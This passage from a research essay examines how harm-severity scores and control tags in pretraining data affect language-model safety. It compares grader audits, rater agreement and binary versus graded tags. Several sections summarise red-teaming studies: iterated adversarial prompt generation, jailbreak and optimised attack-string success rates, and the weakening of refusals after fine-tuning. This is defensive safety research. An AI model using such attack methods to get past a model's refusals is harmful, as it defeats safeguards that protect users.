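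The levels do retain some order. Claude called 2.7% of the predicted 5s severe, against 0.3% of the predicted 3s and 4s, but those percentages represent only about 26 and three documents. The audit doesn't include the average re-graded level for each group, so we can't tell whether the predicted 5s were more harmful overall than the predicted 3s.

Claude graded some of the flagged documents as severe, but only about 4 for every 10,000 documents in the corpus. Correct level-5 tags would therefore be very rare, and most of the text now tagged 5 is mistagged. Claude is a single model, and its decision to move a 3 to a 2 may be debatable, but a domain record graded as severe is much more clearly an error.

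These errors mostly don't contaminate level 0, the safest level, because they give harmless text too high a score. Harmful text scored too low would contaminate it, but the audit didn't measure that error because it sampled only documents scored 3 or above. The earlier test gives some indication of how often it happens, though on a different corpus: the same model scored about a third of the texts below 3 that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or higher.

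### How far people agree on severity

If people can't agree on a text's harm level, nobody can show that a grader has it right. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

In *DisaBench* (2026), a project on disability-related harms in language models, four annotators rated test prompts. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.86 for the type of disability involved, 0.63 for how harmful a prompt was, and between 0.43 and 0.56 for the separate dimensions of severity. The annotators disagreed about where the harm levels began, and their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. But they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

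Disagreements between people also tend to be small. The raters in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) scored model responses on a five-point harm scale and disagreed most often over whether a response was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful". They almost never gave the same response ratings at opposite ends of the scale. The invented four-level grader shows the same pattern. The released classifier breaks from it when it gives a 5 to text that Claude gives a 0 or 1.

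The usual statistics can miss a scale whose middle levels don't work. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, a Google DeepMind study, tested whether each step up a 0–4 scale meant anything. With $S$ as a rater's score and $U=1$ for an item that trained experts had marked unsafe, they checked whether

$$P(U=1\mid S=s)$$

rises with every increase in $s$. They also checked whether raters gave unsafe items higher scores than safe ones overall. On a set of AI-generated images, groups of Latino and East Asian raters separated safe from unsafe about as well as other groups, but their individual steps followed the experts' judgement least. Among East Asian raters, the chance that an image was unsafe didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Standard rank statistics tracked the broad separation and largely missed the problem with the steps.

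Those raters may not have been careless, since a rater can look unreliable simply because the reference reflects other people's views. When Mishra and colleagues used the judgement of the remaining crowd as the reference instead of the experts', groups of Black raters matched it least on both tests, which had not been the case with the expert reference.

High agreement is easier to reach on a two-level scale, and less informative. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a language model's 1–5 severity scores for counselling dialogues with human verdicts, counting scores of 2 or more as harmful. The model agreed with one annotator on 86.8% of the dialogues, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.33. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, because nearly all the dialogues were harmful. Most pretraining documents are harmless, so a grader that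 called every document in Dolma 3 harmless would still agree with the classifier, using a cutoff of 3, on 95.3% of them.

### When a five-level scale stops working

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a method from educational testing to check whether each level of a scale does any work. Their material was a collection of social media comments that people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Nine of the questions had five possible answers. The model they fitted is

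$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that a rater gives answer $k$, $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how hard the question is to endorse, and $\alpha$ is how reluctant the rater is to flag anything. The threshold $\tau_k$ marks the step from answer $k-1$ to answer $k$.

On a working scale, each threshold is higher than the one before it. Answer 2 is the most likely answer only when $\theta-\delta-\alpha$ is above $\tau_2$ and below $\tau_3$. If $\tau_3$ is lower than $\tau_2$, answer 2 is never the most likely, so it isn't functioning as a separate level.

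Nine language models rated up to 5,990 comments. The thresholds between their rating levels rose in order, as they should, for questions about sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacks, but had no overall order for dehumanization, violence and genocide. The models still agreed with one another about violence, with an alpha of 0.76, so high agreement doesn't prove that they can tell the levels apart.

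Human raters had similar trouble. To get a usable scale from their ratings, Sachdeva and Boudol reduced the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide to two answers each, but kept four for insults. On this evidence, raters make fine distinctions more reliably among milder content than among the most severe. A six-level harm scale that separates severe from very severe therefore relies on the distinctions that raters make least reliably.

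Combining the questions gave much better results. With the same merged answers used for both groups, models and people ranked comments very similarly by overall hatefulness score, with a correlation of 0.92. A developer who wants many levels might therefore do better to combine several coarse questions than to ask one question with many answers.

### Language models lean in different directions

Developers can't correct a language model's scores with a fixed adjustment, because the direction of the bias changes with the task. All nine models in *Rating the Raters* flagged hateful content more readily than the median human did. In a larger set of 33, the more capable models tended to flag less. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the nine models generally gave high ratings less readily than their overall tendency predicted.

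*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) found the opposite bias. Students judged 61% of one small model's responses harmful, while the language model that came closest to them judged 56% harmful. *StereoTales* (2026) compared how people and 23 language models rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotyped associations. The models avoided the top of the scale and usually agreed with one another more than people did. Agreement between two language models may therefore reflect only a shared bias, which is a reason for caution about any test that uses one model to grade another.

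The same model family can also appear accurate in one project and inaccurate in another. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) needed a grader for a pretraining corpus of old books and newspapers. They found that Claude 3 Haiku often gave top scores where human annotators didn't, GPT-3.5 scored too low, and Llama 3.1 matched the annotators well. Maini and colleagues, however, found that Llama 3.1 scored much too high. The two projects used different rubrics and texts, and the human baseline in *Toxicity of the Commons* covered only 15 passages.

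Small changes to the prompt can also affect a grader's answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, would choose the higher of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. The effect was significant for the four least capable of the nine models. Developers have a financial reason to use small graders, since a pretraining corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents.

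### One order or several

Even a perfectly consistent grader has to decide how different kinds of harm compare. Nothing in the texts determines whether a stranger's home address is worse than a slur, so the 0–5 rubric stipulates the answer. A model trained on its tags could learn that level 5 means hate speech, leaked addresses and instructions for crime, with no single property that increases from 0 to 5.

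Arnett and colleagues scored each text from 0 to 3 separately for race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. They chose four levels because they thought a longer scale would be hard to explain to a language model, while a binary one would miss too much. A text that objectively reports stereotypes or violence scores 0, and one that calls for violence scores 3. Turning all five scores into tags would allow 1,024 combinations, most of them very rare. In every category except violence, generally fewer than 5% of texts scored above 0.

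Ratings on separate scales can still be inconsistent. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine of their models rated comments about Muslims higher than the human-based scale predicted, and generally rated comments about gay people lower than predicted. The same level can therefore represent different degrees of hostility depending on the target.

There is also evidence from quality scores that ranking documents is easier than producing ordered groups of them. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web text from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers. They sorted web documents into non-overlapping buckets by score and trained a separate model on each bucket. One bucket counted as better than another if a model trained on it predicted the other bucket's text better than a model trained on that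 text itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_A,B)\le\mathcal{L}(\theta_B,B)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(\theta_A,B)$ is the loss on bucket $B$ of a model trained on bucket $A$.

Nait Saada and colleagues first compared datasets of different quality using artificial data, in which they shuffled the words of some documents. The cleaner sets almost always beat the dirtier ones. Among the classifier's buckets, however, those of average quality beat both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, and many pairs couldn't be ranked. The researchers suggest that the average buckets may be more diverse. They also found that the classifier had partly learned to score short texts higher, because the texts in OpenOrca are short.

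This experiment orders buckets by quality, meaning their value as training data. A harm scale doesn't need that order, because level 0 can be less harmful than level 1 without being better to train on. But the preference for short texts points to a problem that harm graders could also have. A score can rise steadily while tracking a property nobody meant to measure, and dividing the score into more buckets then gives finer control over that property.

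### From label errors to a trained model

An audit estimates $P(h\mid t)$, the mix of true harm levels under a tag. After a prompt $c$, the mix that an ideal model draws on is

$$P(h\mid t,c)\ \propto\ P(h\mid t)\,P(c\mid h,t)$$

so errors matter more when the mislabelled text resembles the prompt. Domain records rarely look like an online quarrel. Suppose the severe text under tag 5 is 50 times as likely as the benign text to contain the opening of such a quarrel. Using the audit's shares of 2.7% and 61%, and leaving the levels in between aside, severe text then outweighs benign text by about two to one. A user who requested level 5 after that prompt could get severe text quite often, even though the audit makes the tag look almost worthless.

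By the same arithmetic, small errors at the safe end are more serious. If 0.1% of the text under tag 0 is abuse that the grader missed, a factor of 50 raises it to nearly 5% of the mix after a hostile prompt. A developer who cares most about the safest level should therefore audit the documents that scored 0. If a random sample of 1,000 contained no harmful text, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, but it could still be the 0.1% in this example.

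These calculations assume that the model learns the tagged text perfectly. A real model may ignore a tag that is usually wrong, or learn a cue that auditors didn't look for. A developer could measure the effect directly by training two models on the same documents, one with the original tags and one with corrected tags, and comparing the text they generate at each harm level.

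## What pretraining with one fixed set of tags achieved

Several teams have each pretrained a model with one tagging scheme and compared it with models trained without tags. These comparisons show how much a coarse tag can achieve. No team retrained the same model with a different number of tags, so the results can't show whether two levels work better than six.

### Two tags on every sentence

The earliest of these runs, from 2023, is also one of the smallest. Korbak and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of varied text. They put a good or bad tag before every sentence except a random 1%. Leaving those sentences untagged brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3 and had a negligible effect on toxicity. Tagging sentences worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, so the results are partly due to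 the short span each tag covered.

When prompted for good text, the model trained with tags produced output with an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. An average this low probably depends on a few bad outputs. If every text scored either 0 or 1, the number of toxic texts in 4,096 would fall from about 58 to four or five. Counts that small are a poor basis for comparing tagging schemes. With scores like these, an experimenter would need roughly 80,000 texts from each model to tell an average of 0.0011 from 0.0008 with reasonable confidence.

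The tags had little effect on general ability. The tagged model predicted the last word of a passage slightly better than the ordinary model did, and it scored nearly as well on a set of language-understanding tests.

Korbak and colleagues then had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, write prompts meant to draw offensive replies from their models, and they fed the more successful prompts back to it as examples. After ten rounds, the tagged model's replies were still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's. But toxicity kept rising from round to round with no sign of levelling off, even though the good tag came before every prompt, so a hostile prompt can evidently override part of the tag's effect.

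The same study includes two methods that use the full score instead of a cut-off, and both did poorly. One of them, reward-weighted regression, multiplies each sentence's training loss by a weight that falls as toxicity rises. At the setting they used, the weight is

$$w=e^{-\text{toxicity}}$$

so the most toxic sentence possible still gets 37% of the weight of a perfectly clean one. It isn't surprising that this reduced toxicity only slightly. The result says little about graded tags, because a weight only changes how much the model learns from a sentence. A tag lets the model learn from the harmful sentence in full and leave that kind of text out later.

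Google used toxicity control tags in PaLM 2, a much larger model from 2023. Korbak and colleagues briefly mention that tagging only a fraction of the pretraining data gave good results. They don't report the number of toxicity levels or the size of the effect, so their account supports partial tagging but doesn't show whether binary or graded tags work better.

### Where the single cut falls

Korbak and colleagues define a sentence's reward as minus its probability of being toxic, and a sentence earns the good tag if its reward is at least a set threshold. A table of settings lists the threshold as 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, but it must be −5.6 × 10⁻⁴, because rewards are never above zero and a positive threshold would make every sentence bad. A good sentence therefore has a toxicity of at most 0.00056, a limit nearly 900 times stricter than the usual cut-off of 0.5.

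In the other two tasks, which covered leaks of personal information and breaches of Python's style guide, the threshold was zero, so one detected violation was enough for a bad tag. A toxicity classifier rarely gives a score of exactly zero, so the strict threshold just above zero probably serves the same purpose.

They chose this threshold after training models at several candidates and comparing the toxicity of each model's output and its divergence from GPT-3. Each model had two tags, but "good" meant something different in each. A developer who uses binary tags therefore still has to choose a point on a graded scale. Trying several thresholds is practical for a model with 124 million parameters, but it would take far more compute in the later runs with hundreds of billions of tokens.

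The cutoff for the good tag is so strict that the tag works like the safest level of a graded scheme. A fair comparison with a six-level scheme would have to keep the cutoff that strict.

The bad tag is much less informative, since it covers both a sentence that scores 0.001 and one that scores 0.99. The good tag may also exclude text that isn't abusive, because at scores this low the grader may be responding to topic or tone. If so, the safest text would also be the blandest. The tagged model's output had a somewhat less varied vocabulary than the ordinary model's, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

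### One warning tag for unsafe text

Maini and colleagues had six-level scores for their whole corpus but used a single tag, a special token that marks potentially unsafe content. They scattered it through unsafe passages instead of placing it at the front, and never added it to safe text. Each word after the first in an unsafe passage has a 5% chance of getting a tag before it. A 200-word passage therefore gets about ten tags, while a 20-word sentence has a 38% chance of getting none.

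Their paper says the tag goes on every segment identified as unsafe, but it gives no cut-off on the 0–5 scale. The name of one of their released models, listed on locuslab's Hugging Face page *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, includes "rephrase123", "ref45" and "metadata45_10p". The first two match how the paper treats text scoring 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, so the third probably means that this model had tags on text scoring 4 or 5, at 10% of positions. A related model's name has only "metadata_5p" there, so the rule for the preferred 5% rate remains uncertain. If the cut-off was 4, a passage of social stereotypes, which the rubric scores at 3, would carry no warning.

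Maini and colleagues used the six levels to decide how to process each text before training, but they trained the model with only the warning, not the scores. They kept text that scored 0, rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained its risks, and turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They then turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

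### Turning the warning into a search rule

A user can't ask for safe text by supplying this tag, because it only marks unsafe text. What the model offers instead is a running estimate of danger. If training inserts the tag at 5% of positions in unsafe text and nowhere else, an ideal model's probability that the tag comes next, given the text $x$ so far, is

$$P(\text{tag next}\mid x)=0.05\times P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)$$

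A passage that is certainly unsafe gives 5%, and one with an even chance of being unsafe gives 2.5%. This derivation isn't in the paper, but it shows that a binary tag can still produce a graded signal. The signal measures how likely the text is to be unsafe, not how bad it is. A passage that certainly contains a moderate insult can get a higher reading than one that may contain a death threat.

Safe Beam Search uses this signal in a modified beam search. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each with its most likely next tokens, and keeps the extended texts with the highest overall probability. Before that final selection, Safe Beam Search checks how likely the warning tag is to come next in each extended text and discards the half with the highest probabilities.

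Suppose the search keeps two texts at a time, and the candidates after "my neighbour is a" are, from most to least probable, "clown", "teacher", "menace" and "plumber". If the warning is most likely after "clown" and "menace", the search drops those two and continues with "teacher" and "plumber". Ordinary beam search would have kept "clown" and "teacher".

The rule always discards two of the four candidates, even if all four are harmless or all four are harmful, so it needs only a ranking. In training, a long unsafe passage almost always contains tags, so an ideal model would treat a long stretch without tags as evidence of safety. After 100 untagged words, the odds that the text is unsafe would fall by a factor of about 170. The probability would therefore be unreliable for detecting harm in a long text, since it could be tiny even when the content is harmful. But candidates of the same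 length all get the same reduction, so their order doesn't change.

### How much the tag added

Maini and colleagues' main test measures how safe models remain after further training. They taught 1.7-billion-parameter models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. Such training often weakens a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model carries out after this fine-tuning.

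| Pretraining data | Warning tags | Attack success after maths training |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified web data | None | 38.8% |
| Only text scoring 0 | None | 43.8% |
| Score 0, plus rewritten text | None | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | None | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | None | 20.0% |
| All of these interventions | During pretraining | About 8% |
| Standard pretraining | Only in fine-tuning | About 30% |

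The second row supports keeping harmful material in some form, because a model trained on only the safest text became easier to exploit than one trained on everything.

Maini and colleagues emphasise the gap between the last two rows, where attack success is almost four times as high if tags are added only in fine-tuning. But the model in the last row had standard pretraining, so it probably also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education. It is fairer to compare each tagged model with its closest untagged counterpart. Early tagging still looks better that way, but by much less than a factor of four. Tags in fine-tuning lowered attack success from 38.8% to about 30%, a drop of roughly 9 percentage points, or about a quarter. Tags in pretraining lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%, a drop of roughly 12 points, or more than half.

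Even the drop from 20.0% to 8% may not be due to the tag alone. The tagged model must have seen some unsafe text in its original form, since that is the text the tag marks. It also got tagged examples during instruction training. Maini and colleagues don't specify whether the 8% figure comes from ordinary generation or from Safe Beam Search.

Tagging 5% of positions gave a lower attack success rate than tagging 3% or 10%. That experiment changed how often one warning appears, but not how many different warnings a text could get.

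### When tagging starts

The best time to introduce tags depends on whether anyone uses them at generation time. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reused the rewritten text, refusals and warning tag of Maini and colleagues, again in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Three models were trained on only safe text until the interventions began, which was at the start of a 600-billion-token run, after 20% or after 60%. A fourth was trained on safe text alone. The table shows which starting points led to the lowest attack success.

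| Test | Ordinary generation | Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

In the first three tests, Safe Beam Search worked best when the model had trained with the warning tag from the start. Sam and colleagues suggest that more training with the tag makes the model's tag probabilities more reliable, though they haven't tested this directly. But in the last row's test, where an algorithm searched for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added after a harmful request, the models that had started training on safe text resisted best.

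A later start also means training on less intervention data, so timing and amount changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more intervention data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that the amount isn't the whole explanation.

The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier on each model's internal activations to separate safe web text from unsafe text, as labelled by GPT-4o-mini. It did best on models that had seen the tag from the beginning, and starting early helped much less when there were no tags. So one binary tag can make a model represent the difference between safe and unsafe text more clearly. Whether it also makes the model represent degrees of harm is unknown, but the same method could test that with little compute, by training the classifier to predict the scores from 0 to 5 and checking whether it can distinguish neighbouring levels.

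Korbak and colleagues had also found that tags work better when a model trains with them for longer. They compared a model trained with tags throughout to one that used tags only for the second half of its data, with both seeing the same amount of text. On the task measuring leaks of personal information, where lower is better, the model with tags throughout scored 0.0013 and the other scored 0.0018. There was also a clear gap in toxicity. Because they always requested the good tag at generation time, their setting is closer to Safe Beam Search than to ordinary generation.

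### Verdicts and comments in the 2026 runs

Two later projects put the safety signal after the text it describes. In *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a small classifier judges each short segment of a document, and a tag after the segment marks it as safe or unsafe. An unsafe tag also gives the type of harm, such as violence, but not its severity. The document ends after an unsafe tag, so the model learns to stop writing once it has judged its own text unsafe.

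Li and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with one fixed set of tags on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. It resisted attacks better than both an untagged model and the model Maini and colleagues released. The second comparison can't isolate the effect of the verdicts, because the two models also differ in their data and later training.

Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test in a small artificial world of invented drugs and their effects, where the only harmful act is to name a drug that causes a given injury. One model with 135 million parameters trained on data that never did this. Another trained on the same data with verdicts added, both in pretraining and in the examples that taught it to answer questions. Li and colleagues then attacked each model by writing the first word of its reply. The attack succeeded 30.6% of the time without verdicts and 7.6% with them.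 After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 43.2% and 2.2%. The model with verdicts answered 75% of safe questions correctly, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. The model without verdicts had worked out harmful answers from harmless facts, which neither a binary nor a graded tag on the training text alone would reveal.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reduced its 0–5 harm scores to a single cut at 3 and used comments instead of tags. A language model wrote a short first-person reflection on every document above the cut, and on an equal quantity of harmless text so that reflections wouldn't appear only beside harmful content. The reflections average 53 tokens, which is enough to describe what is wrong with a text and how serious it is. They can therefore keep some of the detail that the binary cut loses, but a user can't use them to request a particular level of harm.

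That project also found that timing matters more in larger runs. On moral dilemmas about AI behaviour, the advantage of reflections from the start over reflections only at the end grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens to 19 in one with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. But reflections at the end were enough for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Reflections aren't control tags, but the result is a reason to be careful about extending findings from a model with 124 million parameters to much larger ones.

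### Why teams with graded scores used binary tags

None of these teams reports trying several levels and finding them worse. Maini and colleagues say a warning should help the model separate safe from unsafe text and let a search procedure avoid the unsafe text, but they don't explain why they used one warning instead of five. Korbak and colleagues also present their two tags as a design choice and don't compare them with a larger set.

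The most likely reason is that their methods only needed a yes or no. A rule that ends a document either applies or doesn't, and a project that attaches comments has to decide which documents get one. All the safety tests also measure how harmful the model is at its safest setting, so a team that never requests level 3 would see no measurable gain from teaching it.

Maini and colleagues may also have used a single tag because their grades were unreliable, though they don't give this as a reason. They knew that their graders separated the six levels poorly, and they deliberately favoured catching harmful text over grading it accurately.

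Safe Beam Search could use graded tags with little change. Instead of ranking candidates by the probability of one warning, it could rank them by expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,P(\text{level }k\mid x)$$

Suppose one continuation has a 60% chance of containing mild swearing (level 1), another has a 20% chance of containing a threat (level 5), and both are otherwise harmless. A binary warning that starts at level 1 makes the first look three times as dangerous as the second. If the warning starts at level 4, only the second looks dangerous. Expected harm is 0.6 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so the search would avoid the second first. This ranking assumes that level 5 is five times as bad as level 1. The rubric doesn't establish that, but a developer could choose other weights without retraining.

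Grading the tags would require no additional scoring, since these teams had already scored their corpora. But testing whether the additional levels helped would require a second pretraining run, which is expensive.

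## Pretraining runs that compared coarse and fine tags

Two teams have pretrained models with both coarse and fine tags on real text, and a third has done so on artificial grammars. In each case the coarse tags can be derived from the fine ones, so an ideal model would lose nothing by switching to fine tags. The actual results were mixed. Two-decimal toxicity scores controlled toxicity far worse than two fixed values did, while one-decimal quality scores seemed to help a model learn slightly faster than whole-number scores.

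### Two numbers against two sentences

Prabhumoye and colleagues ran the toxicity experiment. Their MEDA scheme is binary, although its two tags, "toxicity: 0.1" and "toxicity: 0.5", are written as numbers. Their INST scheme uses the same two cut-offs but writes each tag as a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Comparing the two schemes therefore tests wording, not granularity.

They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on 96 million or 150 million samples. On average over these four configurations, requesting non-toxic text cut toxicity probability by 54% with MEDA and 61% with INST, and they named INST the better strategy. But INST tagged 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1, and MEDA tagged only 50%. Their appendix includes enough variants to compare the two at equal shares. These are the reductions in toxicity probability for the smallest configuration:

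| Share of clean samples tagged | Number (MEDA) | Sentence (INST) |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 43.5% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| 90% | 59.9% | 59.3% |

Neither wording is consistently better. The share of clean text that carries the tag matters much more, so a fair test of granularity also has to hold that share constant.

The tags' advantage over filtering may come partly from a stricter limit on what counts as safe. Prabhumoye and colleagues also trained models without tags after replacing every sample that scored above a threshold with cleaner text. In the smallest configuration, toxicity probability fell by 18.5% with a threshold of 0.5, by 30.8% with 0.4 and by 36.8% with 0.35. Their safe tags cover only text that scores below 0.1.

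### Two-decimal scores

Only one extra model, MEDA-R, tested finer tags. It had 357 million parameters and was trained on 96 million samples. Its tags gave the sample's Perspective score to two decimals, such as 0.01 or 0.67. The description suggests that the other settings were the same as in MEDA. If so, samples between 0.1 and 0.5 still had no tag, and MEDA's two tag values became about sixty, with ten below 0.1 and about fifty from 0.5 upwards.

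MEDA-R reduced toxicity probability by 7%, compared with 36% for MEDA, and expected maximum toxicity by 5%, compared with 22%. The paper's appendix gives different figures for the same MEDA configuration, 49.8% and 24.0% with the tag and 13.2% and 5.9% without it. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but MEDA-R did much worse than MEDA on either set of numbers. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested on about 100,000 prompts, so the gap is far too large to be sampling error, though they don't report repeating the training run.

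Models trained with tags are slightly less toxic than the baseline even when the prompt contains no tag. In this configuration, that reduction was 7% for INST, 8% for MEDA with 90% of clean samples tagged, and 13% for standard MEDA. MEDA-R's 7% reduction when asked for clean text was about as good as what the other models achieved without a tag, so asking seems to have had almost no effect.

Noise in the scores can't produce that result alone. All ten low values mark text that scored below 0.1, so even if the second decimal were random, an ideal model would respond to any of them as MEDA responds to its single safe tag. That leaves three theoretically possible causes: too little text per value, a model that didn't learn the values, or a request for the wrong value.

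### Why the scores may have failed

Scarcity looks like a weak explanation. About 3.6 million samples carried a toxic tag, or roughly 70,000 for each of the fifty or so high values, although the highest scores must have had far fewer. The safe values had many more samples. With MEDA's settings, about 16.6 million carried a score below 0.1, an average of 1.7 million per value.

The variant of MEDA that tagged 11% of clean samples used a similar amount of text. It had 3.7 million safe-tagged samples, all with the same value, and still cut toxicity probability by 43.5%. Extrapolating the trend between that variant and standard MEDA down to 1.7 million samples gives a reduction of about 40%, far more than 7%. The comparison is imperfect because the variant kept a single toxic tag, while MEDA-R split both the toxic and safe tags.

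The model may have failed to connect the values. A tokeniser with about 50,000 entries, like the one used here, often stores two-digit strings as single tokens. If "08" and "09" are separate tokens, they start out unrelated, and the model has to learn separately for each of the ten low values that it means clean text. If the tokeniser splits the digits, all ten values share a token for the zero after the decimal point, and the model can learn to associate that token with clean text.

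Distinguishing values that differ only in the second decimal is also of little use to the model, because that digit can change with how a document is scored. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored ten documents twice, once whole and once by averaging the scores of 2,000-character chunks. For the five documents that scored below 0.1 when whole, chunking left one score almost unchanged, lowered one by 0.008, raised two by about 0.02 and raised one by 0.12. Under MEDA-R, a change of 0.02 moves a document by two tags. Under MEDA, a document's score would have to cross the untagged band between 0.1 and 0.5 for it to get the opposite tag, and none of the ten did.

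Prabhumoye and colleagues may have prompted MEDA-R with the wrong tag, but they don't report which one they used. If they reused MEDA's "toxicity: 0.1", the new model had rarely or never seen that tag on clean text, because clean samples now carried values such as 0.07. If they used 0.00, they may have picked a very rare value. The five clean documents in their chunking test all scored between 0.076 and 0.086, so their tags would have been 0.08 or 0.09. Five documents are weak evidence about a whole corpus, but they suggest that scores cluster near the top of the clean range.

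This last explanation best fits an effect near zero, and it is the easiest to check. Someone with the finished model could prompt it with each value from 0.00 to 0.09 and a few high ones. If 0.08 worked and 0.00 didn't, the problem would be the choice of tag. If none of them changed the output, the model would have failed to learn the scores.

Model size might matter too. With 150 million training samples, the sentence tags reduced toxicity probability by 59.7% at 357 million parameters, 63.5% at 1.3 billion and 69.5% at 8.3 billion. If larger models make better use of two tags, they might also make better use of sixty, but MEDA-R was trained only at the smallest size. Prabhumoye and colleagues describe their view of toxicity as binary and leave degrees of toxicity to future research. MEDA-R shows that raw scores can fail badly, but it isn't evidence against using four or six well-populated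 levels, which would avoid most of these problems.

### Finer quality scores and learning speed

The result that favours fine tags concerns learning rather than control. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus that a classifier has filtered for educational value. The corpus keeps only documents whose score rounds to 3 or more, so the coarse tags, which are whole-number scores, have three possible values. The fine tags used the same classifier's scores to one decimal, written as two digits from 25 to 50, so they have 26.

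Because the scores and documents are the same in both versions, this is a much cleaner comparison than most. Fan and colleagues put each kind of tag before the text in one set of models and after it in another. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Tag | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Quality score, 3 values | 46.6 | 47.1 |
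| Quality score, 26 values | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Five blank tokens | 47.1 | – |

With fine scores placed before the text, the model matched the untagged model's final average after only 60 billion tokens. Fan and colleagues conclude that tags in this position speed up learning only when they are fine-grained. The results for topic labels seem to support this, but the coarse and fine labels came from different labellers. Classifiers chose the coarse labels from a fixed list, while a language model wrote its own phrases for the fine ones.

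About two-thirds of the difference in average performance between coarse and fine quality scores comes from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model with coarse scores got 41.0 on it, the one with fine scores got 45.4, and the untagged model got 45.1, so the coarse scores hurt performance there more than the fine ones helped. Without that benchmark, the averages are 46.9 with no tag, 47.3 with coarse scores and 47.6 with fine ones. Both kinds of tag then beat no tag, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.3.

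Fan and colleagues repeated a configuration with three random seeds only if it beat the untagged model. The fine-tag result is therefore an average of three runs, while the coarse-tag result is a single run that might have been unlucky. An earlier paper, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), also reported no speed-up from coarse quality scores, but both papers give the same nine benchmark scores, so this is the same run and not a replication.

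Fan and colleagues also trained a model with the same five blank tokens, newly added to the vocabulary, in front of the text, so the tokens carried no information about any particular document. That model still averaged 47.1, so 0.4 of the 0.6 points that the fine scores gained over no tag might have nothing to do with the scores. The model paid different amounts of attention to the blank tokens depending on a document's quality, which suggests that it had partly learned to distinguish quality without being given scores.

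### When the model has to predict the score

The order reversed when the tag came after the text. Models trained with coarse scores averaged 47.1, against 46.8 for fine ones. A tag placed there can't help the model predict the document, and predicting the tag becomes an extra task.

Fan and colleagues suspected that the harder task took up too much of the model's capacity. To test this, they trained small classifiers on each model's internal activations. The classifiers for the model with fine scores predicted document quality as well as or slightly better than those for the model with coarse scores, but they predicted topic less well. That supports the explanation, although the effect on the benchmarks is again fragile. It comes from Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, on which the model with fine scores got 36.5 and the model with coarse scores got 40.6. Without that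 test, both models average 48.0.

Fan and colleagues also asked their model to write the two-digit score after a document, and its answers were highly accurate. A language model of modest size can therefore learn a numeric scale with 26 values. This doesn't show that MEDA-R had learned its tags, because Fan and colleagues' model was four times the size and had to recognise scores rather than generate text to match them. But the result weakens the argument that small models can't learn two-digit tags.

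### Leaving out a fine tag

All the models in the comparison that were trained with tags in front of the text were tested with an empty tag, which may have lowered some of their results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tested the model trained with coarse scores with "Quality Score: 5" before each question. Its average rose from 46.6 to 47.0, and nearly all the gain came from CommonsenseQA, where it had done badly. Part of the gap between the models trained with coarse and fine scores may reflect how much each relied on a tag that was missing during testing.

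*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied this dependence with artificial languages. Each text starts as a single symbol, which five rounds of rules expand into a longer sequence. Each round uses one of two rule sets, chosen at random. A tag could reveal the choices for the first zero, one, three or five rounds, which gives 1, 2, 8 or 32 possible tags. Half of the training texts carried the tag and half had blanks in its place.

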